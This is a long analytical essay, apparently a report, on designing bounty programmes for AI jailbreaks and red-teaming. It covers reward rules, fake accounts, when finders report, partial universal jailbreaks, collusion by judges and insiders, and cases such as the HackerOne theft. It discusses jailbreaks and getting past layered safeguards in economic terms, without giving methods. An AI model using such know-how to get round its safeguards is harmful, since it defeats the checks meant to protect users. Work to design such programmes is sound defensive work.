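An organiser can choose which abuse to allow. The geometric family that Tang and Zhang describe also contains a collusion-proof rule, which always pays out the full $10,000 and still gives each recruiter half of what the next person gets. Under this rule, three people gain nothing by posing as one. But if Ivo recruited Dana, she can raise her income from $6,667 to $8,571 by adding one fake account, and the increase comes entirely out of Ivo's share.

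Tang and Zhang propose a second kind of rule that allows a little of both abuses. The person in position i of a chain of n gets

bⁿ⁻ⁱ × B / (1 + b)ⁱ,

where B is the budget and b is a number between 0 and 1 that the organiser chooses. A recruiter gets b(1 + b) times what the next person gets. To compare this with the earlier rules, set b to about 0.366, so that each recruiter again gets half, and set the budget so that a lone finder gets $10,000. MIT's rule appears in the table with the finder's payment scaled up to the same amount.

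| People in the chain | MIT's rule, total | Double geometric rule, total | Tang and Zhang's compromise, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 2 | $15,000 | $10,000 | $10,981 |
| 3 | $17,500 | $7,778 | $9,378 |
| 4 | $18,750 | $5,556 | $7,356 |

If the total payout for a given number of people is above $10,000, a lone finder can earn more by pretending to be that many people. Real groups of that size can earn more by posing as one person if the total is below $10,000. Under the compromise, Dana gains $981 by inventing one recruiter, but inventing a second would leave her worse off than being honest. Three real people gain $622 by posing as one, compared with $2,222 under the double geometric rule.

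A larger b makes collusion harder and fake accounts more rewarding. With b = 0.5, three people no longer gain by posing as one, though four still do, and a single fake account raises a lone finder's income by 17% instead of 10%. Tang and Zhang prove that fake accounts can never more than double anyone's income. They regard large colluding groups as impractical because people would have to make deals with others several steps away in the chain. That is plausible for strangers on a question-and-answer site, but less so for red-teamers who share a chat group.

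The compromise makes the most sense where accounts cost something. If an extra account costs Dana more than $981, she won't open one, and the remaining problem is collusion by groups of three or more.

### Testing a one-level bonus

For an AI bounty, the simplest arrangement would be a single bonus for whoever directly recruited the finder. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply here, because no one comes between that recruiter and the finder. But public registration creates a different conflict.

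Suppose a finder who came alone gets $10,000 and a recruiter gets a $1,000 bonus. The organiser can add the bonus to the reward or take it out of the finder's share. Dana, the finder, can cheat by inventing a recruiter if she came alone, or by registering again without naming Ivo if he recruited her.

| Source of the $1,000 bonus | Finder with a recruiter gets | Gain from inventing a recruiter | Gain from dropping a real one |
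|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the reward | $10,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Half added, half from the finder | $9,500 | $500 | $500 |
| Taken from the finder | $9,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

The gain from inventing a recruiter and the gain from dropping a real one always add up to the bonus, because every dollar the organiser takes from the finder to discourage the first is a dollar the finder can recover by doing the second. Only the costs of cheating can prevent both. If Dana hasn't registered yet, she can easily drop Ivo by typing in the site's address instead of following his link. If she already has an account, she needs a new one and loses any reputation the old one had. Inventing a recruiter always requires an extra account. The organiser should therefore pay the bonus on top of the reward, as MIT did, and keep the bonus below the identity cost.

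If a fake identity costs $2,000, a $1,500 bonus for a single finding is too small to make a fake recruiter profitable. But Dana can use the same fake recruiter again, and after two findings she would have collected $3,000 from an account that cost her $2,000. The organiser can prevent this by paying the bonus only for a recruit's first accepted finding. Dana would then have to spend another $2,000 on a new account to earn a second bonus.

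The bonus must also be large enough that Ivo gains by telling Dana about the scheme. Suppose he is searching too, with a 20% chance of finding the failure, and that Dana's chance would be 50%. Only the first finder gets the $10,000, and both are equally fast. If Ivo tells Dana, there is a 10% chance that both find the failure, and in half of those cases she beats him to it. That costs him $500 on average. He collects the bonus only if Dana wins the reward, which happens 45% of the time, so it must be at least $1,111 to cover his loss. If many others are already searching, one more rival makes less difference to Ivo, so a smaller bonus is enough.

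A recruiting bonus also weakens the rules for duplicates. Under the halving rule, Dana earns nothing extra by reporting a failure from a second account, even if accounts are free. If the second account counts as her recruit and earns her a $1,000 bonus, she has a reason to open it. The organiser must then rely on the identity cost again, which the halving rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

Real friends are harder to stop. If Dana and Ruth would both have joined anyway, Ruth can register first and claim to have recruited Dana. An identity check doesn't catch this, and the claim may even be partly true. The organiser has to count these bonuses as part of the cost of recruiting. If half of all bonuses go to such pairs, the organiser pays two bonuses for each person the scheme really brings in.

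This suggests that referral bonuses suit invitation-only programmes better than public ones. Getting a second account past an application process takes time and risks exposure, so the organiser can offer a larger bonus before fake recruits become profitable. A recruit also can't easily bypass her recruiter by signing up alone, and the recruiter can tell the organiser something about her skills.

### Referral rewards in AI red-teaming

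AI contests seem to have rarely used referral rewards. The clearest example is a prize draw in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest. Gray Swan offered five Apple laptops and told participants they could improve their chances by inviting friends.

Unlike all the rules above, this one rewards the invitation, whether or not the friend ever finds anything. People have a reason to invite anyone who will sign up, and a fake friend earns them the same reward as a real one unless the organiser checks. The sums are small, though. Suppose 2,000 people each hold one ticket, a laptop is worth $1,000, and every invitation adds a ticket. One more ticket then adds about $2.50 to a person's expected winnings, which is hardly worth the effort of opening an account by hand. Someone who could automate the process and invent 100 friends would have expected winnings of about $240.

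Gray Swan does not appear to have published how many people joined through invitations, what they found, or how many of them were real. The size of the contest doesn't show how many people the invitations brought in, since cash prizes and publicity also attracted people. The draw shows that an AI contest can include a referral reward, but provides no evidence that the reward brings in findings.

The innovation contest in *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* is a closer parallel to an AI bounty than the balloon hunt, because its organisers wanted people with unusual ideas rather than as many searchers as possible. They expected a reward for indirect referrals to spread word of the contest beyond close friends, to people who might know someone with a good idea. A one-level bonus is easier to protect but loses that reach.

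An organiser could test fairly cheaply whether a recruiting bonus works for AI failures by offering it to a random half of its participants, recording who invited whom, and comparing how many accepted findings come from the people each half recruits. Fake recruits would inflate the number of new accounts without increasing the number of distinct failures found.

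## Getting findings reported early

An organiser can set a fair reward and handle duplicates well but still learn of a failure months late. Dana might hold back a jailbreak because she expects the reward to rise, or because someone has already won this round's prize and the next contest or model will bring another. She might have part of a universal jailbreak and want to finish it first to win the larger prize. Someone else might offer her more than the organiser does. She might also want to publish her method, which the organiser's terms may forbid.

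### When waiting pays

Let R be the reward Dana can expect today and L the reward she could expect later. Write s for the chance that her finding is still unreported and unrepaired by then, and d for the discount she applies to money that comes late. She should report now if

R ≥ s × d × L.

The chance s depends on the developer as well as on rival finders. When Anthropic's Fable 5 returned at the start of July 2026, after the dispute over export controls, a new classifier blocked in over 99% of cases the jailbreak that had led to the dispute, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The technique was then worth very little to anyone who had been saving it.

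On 9 July 2026 OpenAI doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. Suppose Dana had found one on 23 April, when applications for the GPT-5.5 round opened, and knew the reward would double 11 weeks later. Ignoring the discount for later payment, waiting would have raised her expected reward if her finding had a better than even chance of still qualifying for the reward in July. That corresponds to a risk of losing it below about 6% a week.

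She couldn't have known the top prize would double. It had been $25,000 since OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) opened the previous July. If she had put the chance of a doubling at 20%, her expected later reward would have been $30,000, and she should have waited only if the weekly risk was below about 1.6%.

That surprise can protect OpenAI only once, because finders now know the reward may double without notice. Anthropic's rewards have also risen. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists maximums of $15,000 in August 2024, $25,000 in May 2025 and $35,000 by mid-2026. Finders who notice the pattern will expect a higher L.

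They may also expect R to be lower than advertised. The same essay reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the programme's minimum. According to the essay, robust systems are the most likely explanation, but stinginess can't be ruled out because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it rejects or why.

OpenAI limited how long people could hold back some findings and still be paid. It removed GPT-5.5 from the programme after 27 July, so a jailbreak that worked only on that model could earn $50,000 for less than three weeks.

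### Races, and what happens after someone wins

If only the first reporter is paid, anyone who delays reporting risks losing the reward to someone else. Suppose ten other people each have a 1% chance per week of finding Dana's jailbreak. Even if she knew the reward would double, she should wait no more than about seven weeks for that to happen. With only one such rival, she could wait more than a year.

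So the pressure to report first is weakest for well-guarded models, where the organiser most needs it. If a hundred people have found nothing in three months, the one person who does find something can be fairly confident that nobody else will report it first if they wait.

A race also rewards only the first person to report. In the GPT-5.5 round, OpenAI promised $25,000 only for the first universal jailbreak. A second finder with a different method was promised nothing and had good reason to save it for the next model. Suppose the next prize is $50,000 and she sees a 30% chance that her method will work on the new model and that nobody will beat her to the prize. The organiser would have to offer her about $15,000 now to get the report. If the organiser wants to know about more than one jailbreak, a smaller, fixed payment for each further distinct one would therefore be worth considering.

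Gaps between rounds have the same effect. Because OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* leaves general jailbreaks to private campaigns, someone who finds one between campaigns gains nothing by reporting it that day. OpenAI closed this gap for biological jailbreaks by making its bounty for them permanent. In May 2025 Anthropic left only four days between the planned end of one invitation-only programme and the start of the next. An organiser who can't run a programme all year could accept reports between rounds and promise to pay for them at the next round's rates.

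### Rewards that rise over time

A program can look for the right price by raising the reward until somebody reports. Higher rewards attract people whose search costs were too high for the old reward, but they also give anyone who already has a finding a reason to delay reporting it.

If the reward grows by a fraction g each week and the weekly risk of losing the finding is h, waiting another week pays when

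(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1.

Raising a reward in small, frequent steps is much safer than raising it in large jumps. A reward that doubles steadily over a year grows by about 1.3% a week, so nobody who faces a 2% weekly risk of losing it should wait for the increase. If the organiser instead doubles the reward all at once on a date that everyone knows, the same risk makes it worth holding a finding for up to 34 weeks beforehand.

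Organisers tend to raise rewards because nobody is reporting anything, which is when a rival is least likely to report a finding first. If the weekly risk of that is only 0.5%, even the gradual increase makes waiting worthwhile.

A bonus that expires gives people a reason to report sooner. When OpenAI raised its top security reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, it also offered bonuses for some access-control flaws until 30 April (Neowin, *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*, 2025). Anyone who already knew of such a flaw had about five weeks to report it. Expiring bonuses lose their effect if they return on a schedule, because people then save their findings for the next one. OpenAI's November 2026 changes include short campaigns with their own bonus pools for newly launched features, so someone who finds a flaw in a preview version may hold it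 back until the launch.

### Paying the difference to earlier reporters

An organiser that raises its rewards can remove the gain from waiting by paying recent reporters the new rate too. When OpenAI raised its security bounties in November 2026, it backdated the increase by 30 days for both base bounties and loyalty awards. Pogorelec reports that critical flaws in core products such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000, the same ceiling as in March 2025.

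The 30 days are counted back from the announcement to the date of the award, not the date of the report. Someone who reported in July and was still waiting for a decision therefore got the new rate, while someone whose report OpenAI paid promptly in September got nothing extra. OpenAI didn't mention back-payment when it announced the doubled biological reward in July 2026.

The effect of a promise like this on behaviour depends on how long it lasts. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance each month that the reward will double, and that it will double only once. The organiser has promised to pay her the difference if the reward doubles within a certain time after she is paid.

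| Length of the promise | Dana gains by waiting if her monthly risk of losing the finding is below |
|---|---|
| No back-payment | 9.1% |
| 1 month | 7.6% |
| 6 months | 3.5% |
| 12 months | 1.6% |

A one-month promise barely helps, since Dana can still hope for an increase after the month ends. It does help against increases that people see coming, for instance because of a leak. A one-year promise would remove most of the temptation to wait, but the organiser would pay more whenever rates go up. The organiser could limit the promise to the most serious findings, where a delay does the most harm.

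OpenAI's new loyalty scheme may slightly encourage finders to delay reporting serious flaws. It has five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones, so a newcomer who has found one critical flaw and several minor ones could earn more by reporting the minor ones first. If moving up a tier added 10% to a $30,000 bounty, she would gain $3,000 by reporting the critical flaw last. OpenAI could avoid this by basing each bonus on the tier the finder reaches by the end of the year.

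### Code4rena's exception for urgent flaws

Contests that split rewards among duplicate reports give no advantage for reporting early. Under Code4rena's formula, Dana gets the same share of the reward for a flaw whether she reports it on the first day or the last. For most flaws this does little harm, because the project's owners don't repair anything until the contest is over.

Delayed reporting is dangerous when attackers can already use a flaw. Code4rena therefore has special rules for what it calls "live criticals". If several people report the same flaw and some of the reports qualify under these rules, only those reports are paid from the contest pool. Code4rena says the aim is to reward prompt reporting. In turn, the project's owners agree that until the contest ends they will fix only severe flaws submitted this way and will not leak any other findings.

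The second promise protects the other contestants. Fixing a flaw mid-contest can reveal it to people who hadn't found it, or invalidate work that someone was about to submit.

An AI contest could borrow both rules. The organiser would name in advance the few kinds of failure it wants reported at once, and would pay for those only if they were reported promptly. Contestants could hold their other findings until the deadline. AI organisers also have an advantage, since they can repair the public model immediately and leave the contest's copy unchanged. Other contestants then lose only their share of the urgent finding.

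### Paying for part of a universal jailbreak

A large prize for a complete result gives people a reason to keep partial results secret. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy, 2018) studies this problem in scientific research. In its model, several researchers work on a project with multiple steps, and the first to publish the solution to a step earns a reward. Nobody can start a step without knowing the solutions to all earlier ones. A researcher who solves a step can publish at once or keep quiet and get a head start on the next.

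In the simplest example, two equally able researchers work on two steps, and the second takes twice as long on average as the first. The first step earns a reward of P and the second a reward of Q. If both researchers publish their results immediately, each earns (P + Q)/2 on average.

Now suppose that one of them, say Dana, publishes nothing until she has solved both steps. Half the time she solves the first step before her rival does. She then has a one in three chance of finishing the second while the rival is still on the first, in which case she collects everything. Otherwise the rival catches up and claims P, and they compete for Q on equal terms. If the rival solves the first step before her, he publishes it, and again they compete equally for Q. Her average earnings come to

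(2P + 7Q)/12,

which is more than (P + Q)/2 if Q is greater than 4P. The first step must therefore earn more than a fifth of the total. If $50,000 is split into $5,000 and $45,000, Dana gains about $2,100 on average by keeping quiet. With $15,000 and $35,000, she loses about the same amount.

Banerjee and colleagues extend this to any number of steps that people must solve in order. Publishing immediately is a Nash equilibrium if the reward per expected hour of work on each step is at least α times that of any later step, where α is the ablest person's share of everyone's combined ability. α is one half for two equally able people and one tenth for ten, in which case the first step in the same two-step example would need only about $2,400 of the $50,000. With more competitors, a head start is less likely to last, so a smaller reward is enough to persuade someone to publish. Rewards proportional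 to each step's difficulty always satisfy the condition, and they also work for projects whose steps branch.

If the whole prize goes to whoever completes the last step, keeping earlier solutions secret is a dominant strategy, and it slows everyone down. Suppose ten people face ten steps that each take one person a week on average. They finish in about a week if they share every solution, but even the fastest of them needs between five and six weeks if they share nothing.

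The $10,000 prize for using several prompts in OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) rewarded an intermediate step. If the same team could also win the $25,000 prize for a single prompt, and if that prompt took twice as long to find, $10,000 was well above the $6,250 that the two-person example requires. Now that the $10,000 prize is gone, all awards for partial wins are discretionary. A finder who can't tell whether a partial result will earn $500 or $10,000 has little reason to report it while the full prize is open. Anthropic's payments for near misses in its February 2025 challenge have the same limitation, because finders won't report earlier to get a payment they don't expect.

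In the model, researchers lose by publishing because their rivals read the solution. A bounty differs because Dana reports privately to the organiser, so her rivals learn nothing. However, the organiser may repair the weakness and destroy her progress. Suppose her method works on three of OpenAI's five questions, and she sees a 20% chance of extending it to all five and winning $50,000. Reporting now would put an expected $10,000 at risk, so she should refuse any smaller partial award.

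The organiser could avoid this cost by letting her keep working on an unrepaired copy of the model for a few weeks and paying her the rest of the full prize if she completes the jailbreak. She would then lose nothing by reporting early, so even a small partial award would be enough to persuade her.

### Testers who are paid while they search

Some organisers may prefer to pay selected testers for their time. This can also delay reports if a tester expects the work to end once she finds something.

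*Screening for Breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2021) analyses the general problem, in which one person privately learns at an unpredictable time that a breakthrough has happened, and can prove it whenever she likes. Someone else controls what she receives before and after she discloses it, and would be less generous afterwards. The paper's main example is unemployment insurance, where a worker knows when she gets a job offer and loses her benefits by accepting it.

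They find that the best schemes keep someone who has made a breakthrough indifferent, at every moment, between disclosing it now and disclosing it later. Until she discloses, she gets generous terms that later fall to a low level. In an important special case, the terms drop all at once at a deadline, as unemployment benefits do in Germany and France. More generally, the drop can be gradual, as in Italy. Because the generous terms come early, someone who makes a breakthrough late has little to lose by disclosing it.

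Suppose a tester gets $2,000 a week for at most ten weeks, and the payments stop when she reports a jailbreak. If she finds one at the end of the third week, she gives up $14,000 by reporting it. After the ninth week, she gives up only $2,000. The reward needed to make her report immediately therefore falls as the deadline approaches, whereas a bounty that rises over time does the opposite. It may be simpler to keep paying her for the full ten weeks whatever she reports, so that she loses no pay by reporting early.

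The analysis is less useful for public bounties because it doesn't include rivals and assumes that the person can't use the breakthrough without the other side noticing. Someone with a jailbreak can use or sell it in secret.

### Withheld bugs and sealed claims

*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) contrasts Apple's maximum bounty of $200,000 with the $1.5 million that the broker Zerodium reportedly offered for certain iPhone exploits. An organiser is unlikely to succeed by matching such prices, so Breidenbach and colleagues try to buy the flaw before it is worth anything to an attacker.

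They study *smart contracts*, small programs that hold and pay out money on a public blockchain. Several programmers independently write the same program, and all the versions, or "heads", run side by side. If the heads ever disagree, the program stops and automatically pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. To steal the money, a thief has to find an error that affects every head in the same way.

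Someone who finds an error in one head can claim the bounty or keep searching for an exploit that works on all of them. If she keeps searching, an honest finder may claim first and leave her with nothing. Reporting is the better choice if

bounty > contract's balance / (w × gap + 1).

Here w is the honest searchers' combined speed divided by hers, and the gap is the probability of an error in at least one head divided by the probability of an exploit that works on all of them. Using data from a NASA experiment with independently written programs, Breidenbach and colleagues estimate an average gap of 4,400 for three heads. If she searches as fast as all the honest searchers combined, a bounty of about $230 would protect a contract holding $1 million.

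But the calculation assumes that waiting is risky, and on a blockchain it may not be. Transactions are visible before they become final, and a participant can pay to have hers processed first. The withholder can wait for an honest finder's claim to appear and get her own processed before it. She takes the balance if she finds the full exploit first, and still gets the bounty if she doesn't. She would then report early only if the bounty exceeded the whole balance.

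The usual defence against theft is a cryptographic commitment, in which the finder seals and dates her claim, then opens it later. Nobody can copy the bug from the sealed record, but someone who has been withholding the same bug doesn't need to. As soon as she sees that the finder has sealed a claim, she seals her own and gets it in first.

Breidenbach and colleagues therefore hide even the existence of the claim. In their "submarine commitment", the finder sends a deposit to what looks like an ordinary new address, and only later reveals that the address encodes her claim. The withholder can't see when someone else has made a claim, so she has to keep sealing claims of her own, each with its own deposit. They calculate that a deposit of $278 makes this unprofitable for a $100,000 bounty, with a week of competition and a 25-minute limit on opening a claim.

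Several parts of this don't transfer to AI models. Two language models often give different answers to the same question without either being wrong, so disagreement can't trigger an automatic payment. A smart contract's balance shows how much a thief could take, but there is no similar measure of the harm a biological jailbreak could do. A developer's inbox isn't public, so outsiders can't watch it for rival claims, although an insider could.

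The idea of paying for a break in one layer does carry over to AI systems, many of which have several safeguards, such as the model's training and separate input and output filters. An organiser could pay for a method that defeats one safeguard while the others still hold. How well this works depends on how often a method that defeats one safeguard also defeats the others, and safeguards trained on similar data may well share weaknesses.

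Sealed claims could also help people who find AI failures. If Dana lodges a sealed copy of her report with an independent platform, the company can't later say that someone else reported the same failure first unless it can show an earlier record. But sealing also makes hoarding safe, because she could seal the report today, wait for the reward to double, and open it next spring without losing her priority. The organiser should require her to open it within a few days, and should pay her the rate that applied when she sealed it. The claim should count only if the sealed report was complete enough to reproduce the failure.

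### Non-disclosure terms

A finder may value publication more than the reward, but the organiser can have good reasons for secrecy. The record of a successful biological jailbreak contains both a working method and an answer that nobody should circulate. Leaked test questions would let later participants tune their prompts to them. A repair may also stop only the reported version of an attack, so the organiser can't always name a date after which publication is harmless.

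Researchers object that secrecy makes it hard to judge whether a scheme is fair. The Effective Altruism Forum essay criticises the jailbreak programmes of OpenAI and Anthropic for restricting entry to a narrow, vetted group. Both programmes require non-disclosure agreements. The essay recommends that AI companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports with the amounts paid, leaving out details that would help attackers. It also suggests a trial environment where people without a track record could earn a place.

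The essay gives no example of a finding that went to someone other than the developer because of a non-disclosure agreement, and there seems to be no well-documented case of one. The researcher who complained that a jailbreak still worked after Anthropic had marked it "resolved" was unhappy about the repair and the lack of an answer, not about confidentiality. Findings do reach people other than the developer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that it understood the government had become aware of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nothing suggests that secrecy terms played a part.

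The lack of cases is weak evidence that the terms do no harm, because people who refuse to sign go unrecorded. In OpenAI's programme, people must decide whether to sign before they start testing. Suppose Dana thinks she has a 5% chance of winning the $50,000 prize, which makes entering worth $2,500 to her on average. If she values the freedom to write about her work at $5,000, she won't apply. If she later finds a jailbreak on her own, she may well publish it without telling OpenAI first. An organiser could get some idea of the loss by asking people who drop out after reading the agreement why they left.

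Narrower confidentiality terms would probably keep most of the protection. The prompts, the model's answers and the test questions need to stay secret, but a finder could be allowed to say that she reported a valid jailbreak, when she reported it and what it earned. That would give her some public credit and help others judge what to expect. The agreement should also let her privately warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

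## Collusion among participants, judges and insiders

Organisers also have to decide what participants may tell one another. Code4rena wants them to cooperate and lets them register as a team, which reports under one name and gets one payment. Under Code4rena's *Judging criteria*, a team's reports of the same flaw count as one, so a large team gets no more for that flaw than a person working alone.

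Gray Swan takes the opposite approach and normally bars participants from discussing or sharing jailbreaks until it has awarded all the prizes for a challenge. The rule helps protect prizes such as the 50 awards of $100 for newcomers in its spring 2025 contest. If Dana had shared one working jailbreak with ten friends who were new to the contest, they could have collected $1,000 for a single weakness, and up to ten other newcomers would have missed out.

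The ban also stops two people from combining half-finished methods that neither could complete alone. They could do this by registering as a team, but a payment rule based only on reports and accounts can't distinguish useful teamwork from collusion.

| What happened | What the organiser receives |
|---|---|
| Dana and Ivo found the failure separately | Two reports |
| Dana found it and told Ivo | Two reports |
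| Dana and Ivo worked on it together as a team | One report |
| Dana and Ivo found it separately and agreed to send one report | One report |

The rule has to pay the same amount in the first two cases, and the same amount in the last two. To treat the cases in either pair differently, the organiser needs other evidence, such as records of how each person reached the result.

### Passing a finding to friends

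When Dana told Ivo and Ruth about her finding in the opening example, the three friends together gained $2,500, all at the stranger's expense.

Friends are harder to catch than fake accounts because they can write their reports in their own words. But Dana has to trust them to share the money and not to sell or publish the jailbreak. This is also a risk for the organiser, because every friend Dana tells could misuse the jailbreak before anyone fixes the flaw.

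Registered teams create a similar loophole. Code4rena lets a team member submit a finding either for the team or as an individual. An organiser who copies this arrangement should treat a team and its members as one reporter. Otherwise Dana could report the same failure once for her team and again for herself.

### Agreeing who reports what

Colluders can also avoid duplicate reports by dividing their findings between them. Suppose Dana and Ivo have each found the same two high-risk flaws in a contest that uses Code4rena's formula with r = 0.85. If both report both flaws, each earns 8.5 points. If Dana reports only the first and Ivo only the second, each earns 10. With a $100,000 pool and 100 points held by other contestants, the agreement raises their combined payout from $14,530 to $16,667, and the other contestants lose the difference.

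The organiser loses information as well. Two independent reports are a sign that attackers could find the flaw too, and the agreement hides that.

Two participants can collude by dividing up their reports after both have finished searching, which helps no one else. This is very hard to detect, because the only sign is that two capable people never report the same thing. They may instead have divided the work before they started, which is good for the organiser because it avoids duplicate searching, and the organiser would receive the same reports either way.

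### When side agreements are binding

Agreements like these often depend on trust. Suppose Dana, Ivo and Ruth have all found the same failure, which carries a $10,000 reward. Under the halving rule, they get $2,500 each if all three report it, or $3,333 each if only Dana reports it and splits the money. But Ivo can break his promise and report it too, which earns him $5,000 even if Dana refuses to share hers. If each of them expects the others to do this, all three will report it and get $2,500 each.

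The agreement holds if breaking it costs Ivo more than $1,667. For example, he could leave a deposit with Dana, or she could promise her share of the work through a smart contract that divides the reward automatically. Code4rena recommends such payment-splitting tools to its teams because honest members need to trust one another too.

Fake accounts can undermine these agreements. If Ivo reports from an account that Dana doesn't know is his, he collects $5,000 and still gets a third of her $5,000. Strict identity checks make this harder, so they may help colluders trust one another.

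Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that binding commitments can even help a person who controls all the accounts herself. In their example, a standard economic model of competing firms, each firm chooses its output, and its profit per unit is 10 minus the total output of all firms. With 11 firms, each produces 0.83 units and earns $694 if profits are in thousands of dollars.

An owner who secretly splits her firm into several gains nothing. Profit per unit depends only on total output, so she does best to produce the same amount as before, and the extra names cost money.

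Suppose she can instead register the extra firms publicly beforehand and commit to running each one as an independent business that maximises only its own profit. If she registers 11 firms, each of her ten rivals faces 20 competitors instead of ten and cuts its output to 0.45 units. Each of her firms also produces 0.45 units. Together her firms earn $2,273, while each rival's profit falls to $207. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate that 11 is her best number of firms if each costs $1 to register.

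The commitment is essential because, without it, the rivals would expect a single owner to limit production across all her firms to keep profits per unit up, so they would produce more themselves. The rule is safe against someone who uses false names unless that person can first convince the others that those names will act independently.

A group that convincingly posed as many independent searchers could drive some rivals away from a search for AI failures, because people search less when they expect more competition. An organiser could make this harder by hiding who has entered until the contest ends.

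Mazorra Roig and Della Penna also prove that for a class of symmetric games with very cheap identities, a rule can withstand such commitments only if the players' total earnings shrink roughly as n/2ⁿ. The halving rule shrinks payments at this rate and withstands these commitments, but it still fails against the agreement between three real finders, Dana, Ivo and Ruth.

### Judges who favour a partner

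A judge can help a partner by accepting a bad report, exaggerating its severity or rejecting a rival's report as a duplicate. Suppose a partner is the only person to find a flaw in a $100,000 contest that uses Code4rena's scoring, and the other participants hold 100 points in total. If the judge rates the flaw high risk instead of medium, the partner's payout for it rises from $2,913 to $9,091.

The other contestants pay for the whole increase, so the company that funded the pool has little financial reason to object.

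Organisers sometimes take the judge's fee out of the prize pool. A fixed fee gives the judge no reason to favour either side, but a fee for each accepted finding would encourage judges to accept too many. Even a fixed fee doesn't prevent side deals. If the partner offers half of the extra $6,178, the judge gains $3,089. A judge who would lose $30,000 in future fees if caught has a financial reason to refuse only if the chance of being caught is above about 10%.

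Code4rena lets judges compete in a contest they are judging, but they and any team that includes them must give up their awards. Its *Code of Conduct* also requires participants to disclose conflicts of interest and either withdraw or forfeit their awards. Gray Swan bars its employees, current contractors and anyone involved in internal testing from winning prizes. These rules deal with official ties, but a judge's friend who belongs to no team can still collect an award unless one of them discloses the friendship.

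Rivals are well placed to notice favouritism because they lose money by it. Code4rena usually lets contestants read all the reports after the deadline. Certified participants and the company then have 48 hours to question the judge's preliminary decisions, and nobody may contact judges privately about them. This kind of review works less well for dangerous AI failures, because an organiser can't show a biological jailbreak to a hundred contestants just to let them check its grade.

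A panel of independent judges is a better safeguard there. Suppose the organiser draws three judges at random from a pool of 20 for each report, and two must agree on a higher grade. A corrupt judge has a 15% chance of being on the panel for a partner's report. If each honest judge has a 10% chance of wrongly supporting the higher grade, at least one of the other two will vote with the corrupt judge 19% of the time. The deal succeeds in about 3% of cases, whereas it always succeeds if the corrupt judge decides alone. However, a panel exposes the method to three people instead of one, and any of them could leak it.

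### The HackerOne insider

The people who check reports can also steal them. The best-documented case is from HackerOne, the bug bounty platform that Anthropic uses. According to The Stack (2022), HackerOne says that an employee with access to its reports from 4 April to 23 June 2022 copied other people's findings and resubmitted them for money. The employee contacted seven of HackerOne's customers outside the platform under the name "rzlr".

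The Hacker News (2022) reports that the employee also had a fake HackerOne account, which had received bounties for a handful of reports. Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022) says that HackerOne linked this account to the employee by tracing the payments. The thefts apparently didn't affect what the original finders earned, so customers who paid twice for the same flaw bore most of the loss.

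HackerOne discovered the thefts only because a customer complained on 22 June about a suspicious, threatening message. The message described a flaw similar to one already reported through HackerOne, and the customer doubted that this was a coincidence. HackerOne identified a suspect within 11 hours with the help of logs showing which employees had opened which reports. It cut off the employee's access the next day and fired them on 30 June.

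A Twitter user posting as rzlr accused HackerOne of making "baseless claims" and said they had found serious problems inside the company. The Stack wrote that the timing strongly suggested a connection with the case, but it could not confirm one.

One of the companies rzlr approached, the software firm Sage, replied that it paid only for reports made through HackerOne. When rzlr submitted the flaw there, it duplicated an older report, and Sage paid nothing. An organiser who accepts reports through several channels should therefore check every report against the same list.

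That wouldn't help if the insider took the finding to a different company. Risky Biz News describes years of unproven rumours that HackerOne's staff were stealing reports. Researchers who had found an unusual bug in one company's product would report it to other affected companies and learn that someone already had. The 2022 case showed that such thefts were possible, but it didn't prove the earlier suspicions, since two people can find the same bug independently.

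AI schemes are open to the same abuse because many jailbreaks work on several developers' models. A dishonest triager could read Dana's report to one developer and sell the jailbreak to another before she reports it there. Under a first-reporter rule, she would then get nothing from the second developer. Sending the report to all affected developers at once, as FLARE-AI allows, would leave the triager no time to sell the jailbreak first.

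### What access logs can prove

Logs of who opened each report are most useful when someone steals repeatedly. Suppose an organiser has 100 triagers and five of them, chosen at random, open each report. If one report leaks, there are five suspects. If the same person leaks three, the chance that any particular innocent colleague also opened all three is about one in 15,000, so the logs will probably show only one person who opened them all.

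Checking access logs works less well if some supervisors open every report, and logs don't record what a triager tells a friend in person. Logging must also be in place before the theft. HackerOne had logs, but the employee still had access for more than two months before the customer complained.

Limiting access prevents some thefts. HackerOne's co-founder Alex Rice defended the employee's access as central to the job, but triagers only need to read the reports they check. In a contest, an organiser could also keep most reports sealed until the deadline, when it is too late for an insider to pass a finding to a contestant. Code4rena's judges and the companies that hire it can read reports while the contest is open, which lets them respond to urgent flaws but also lets them leak findings.

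### Planting a failure to find it

Someone with access to a system can create a failure and then claim a reward for finding it. An engineer might leave a gap in a model's safeguards and tell a friend where to look. The two share the bounty, the organiser pays for a problem that the engineer created, and users are at risk until someone fixes it. These flaws differ from those that organisers plant to encourage searching, because they are in the system customers use and only the colluders know about them.

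A campaign on npm, a public library of ready-made program code, is harder to judge. *The Return of PhantomRaven* (Misal and Raj, 2026) reports that between November 2025 and February 2026, someone used more than 50 throwaway accounts to upload 88 packages under names that programmers might type by mistake. Each package looked harmless but fetched further code, which collected programmers' email addresses and details of their companies' systems. An earlier wave of at least 126 packages had over 86,000 downloads.

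The author told Endor Labs, where Misal and Raj work, that there was no malicious intent. The author said the data was meant to show companies that they were vulnerable and to support responsible disclosure or possible bug bounty reports. Endor Labs then softened its wording and noted that the code didn't appear to have taken any passwords or other secrets. Misal and Raj had already objected that the packages collected far more than such a demonstration needed and gave no sign of being research.

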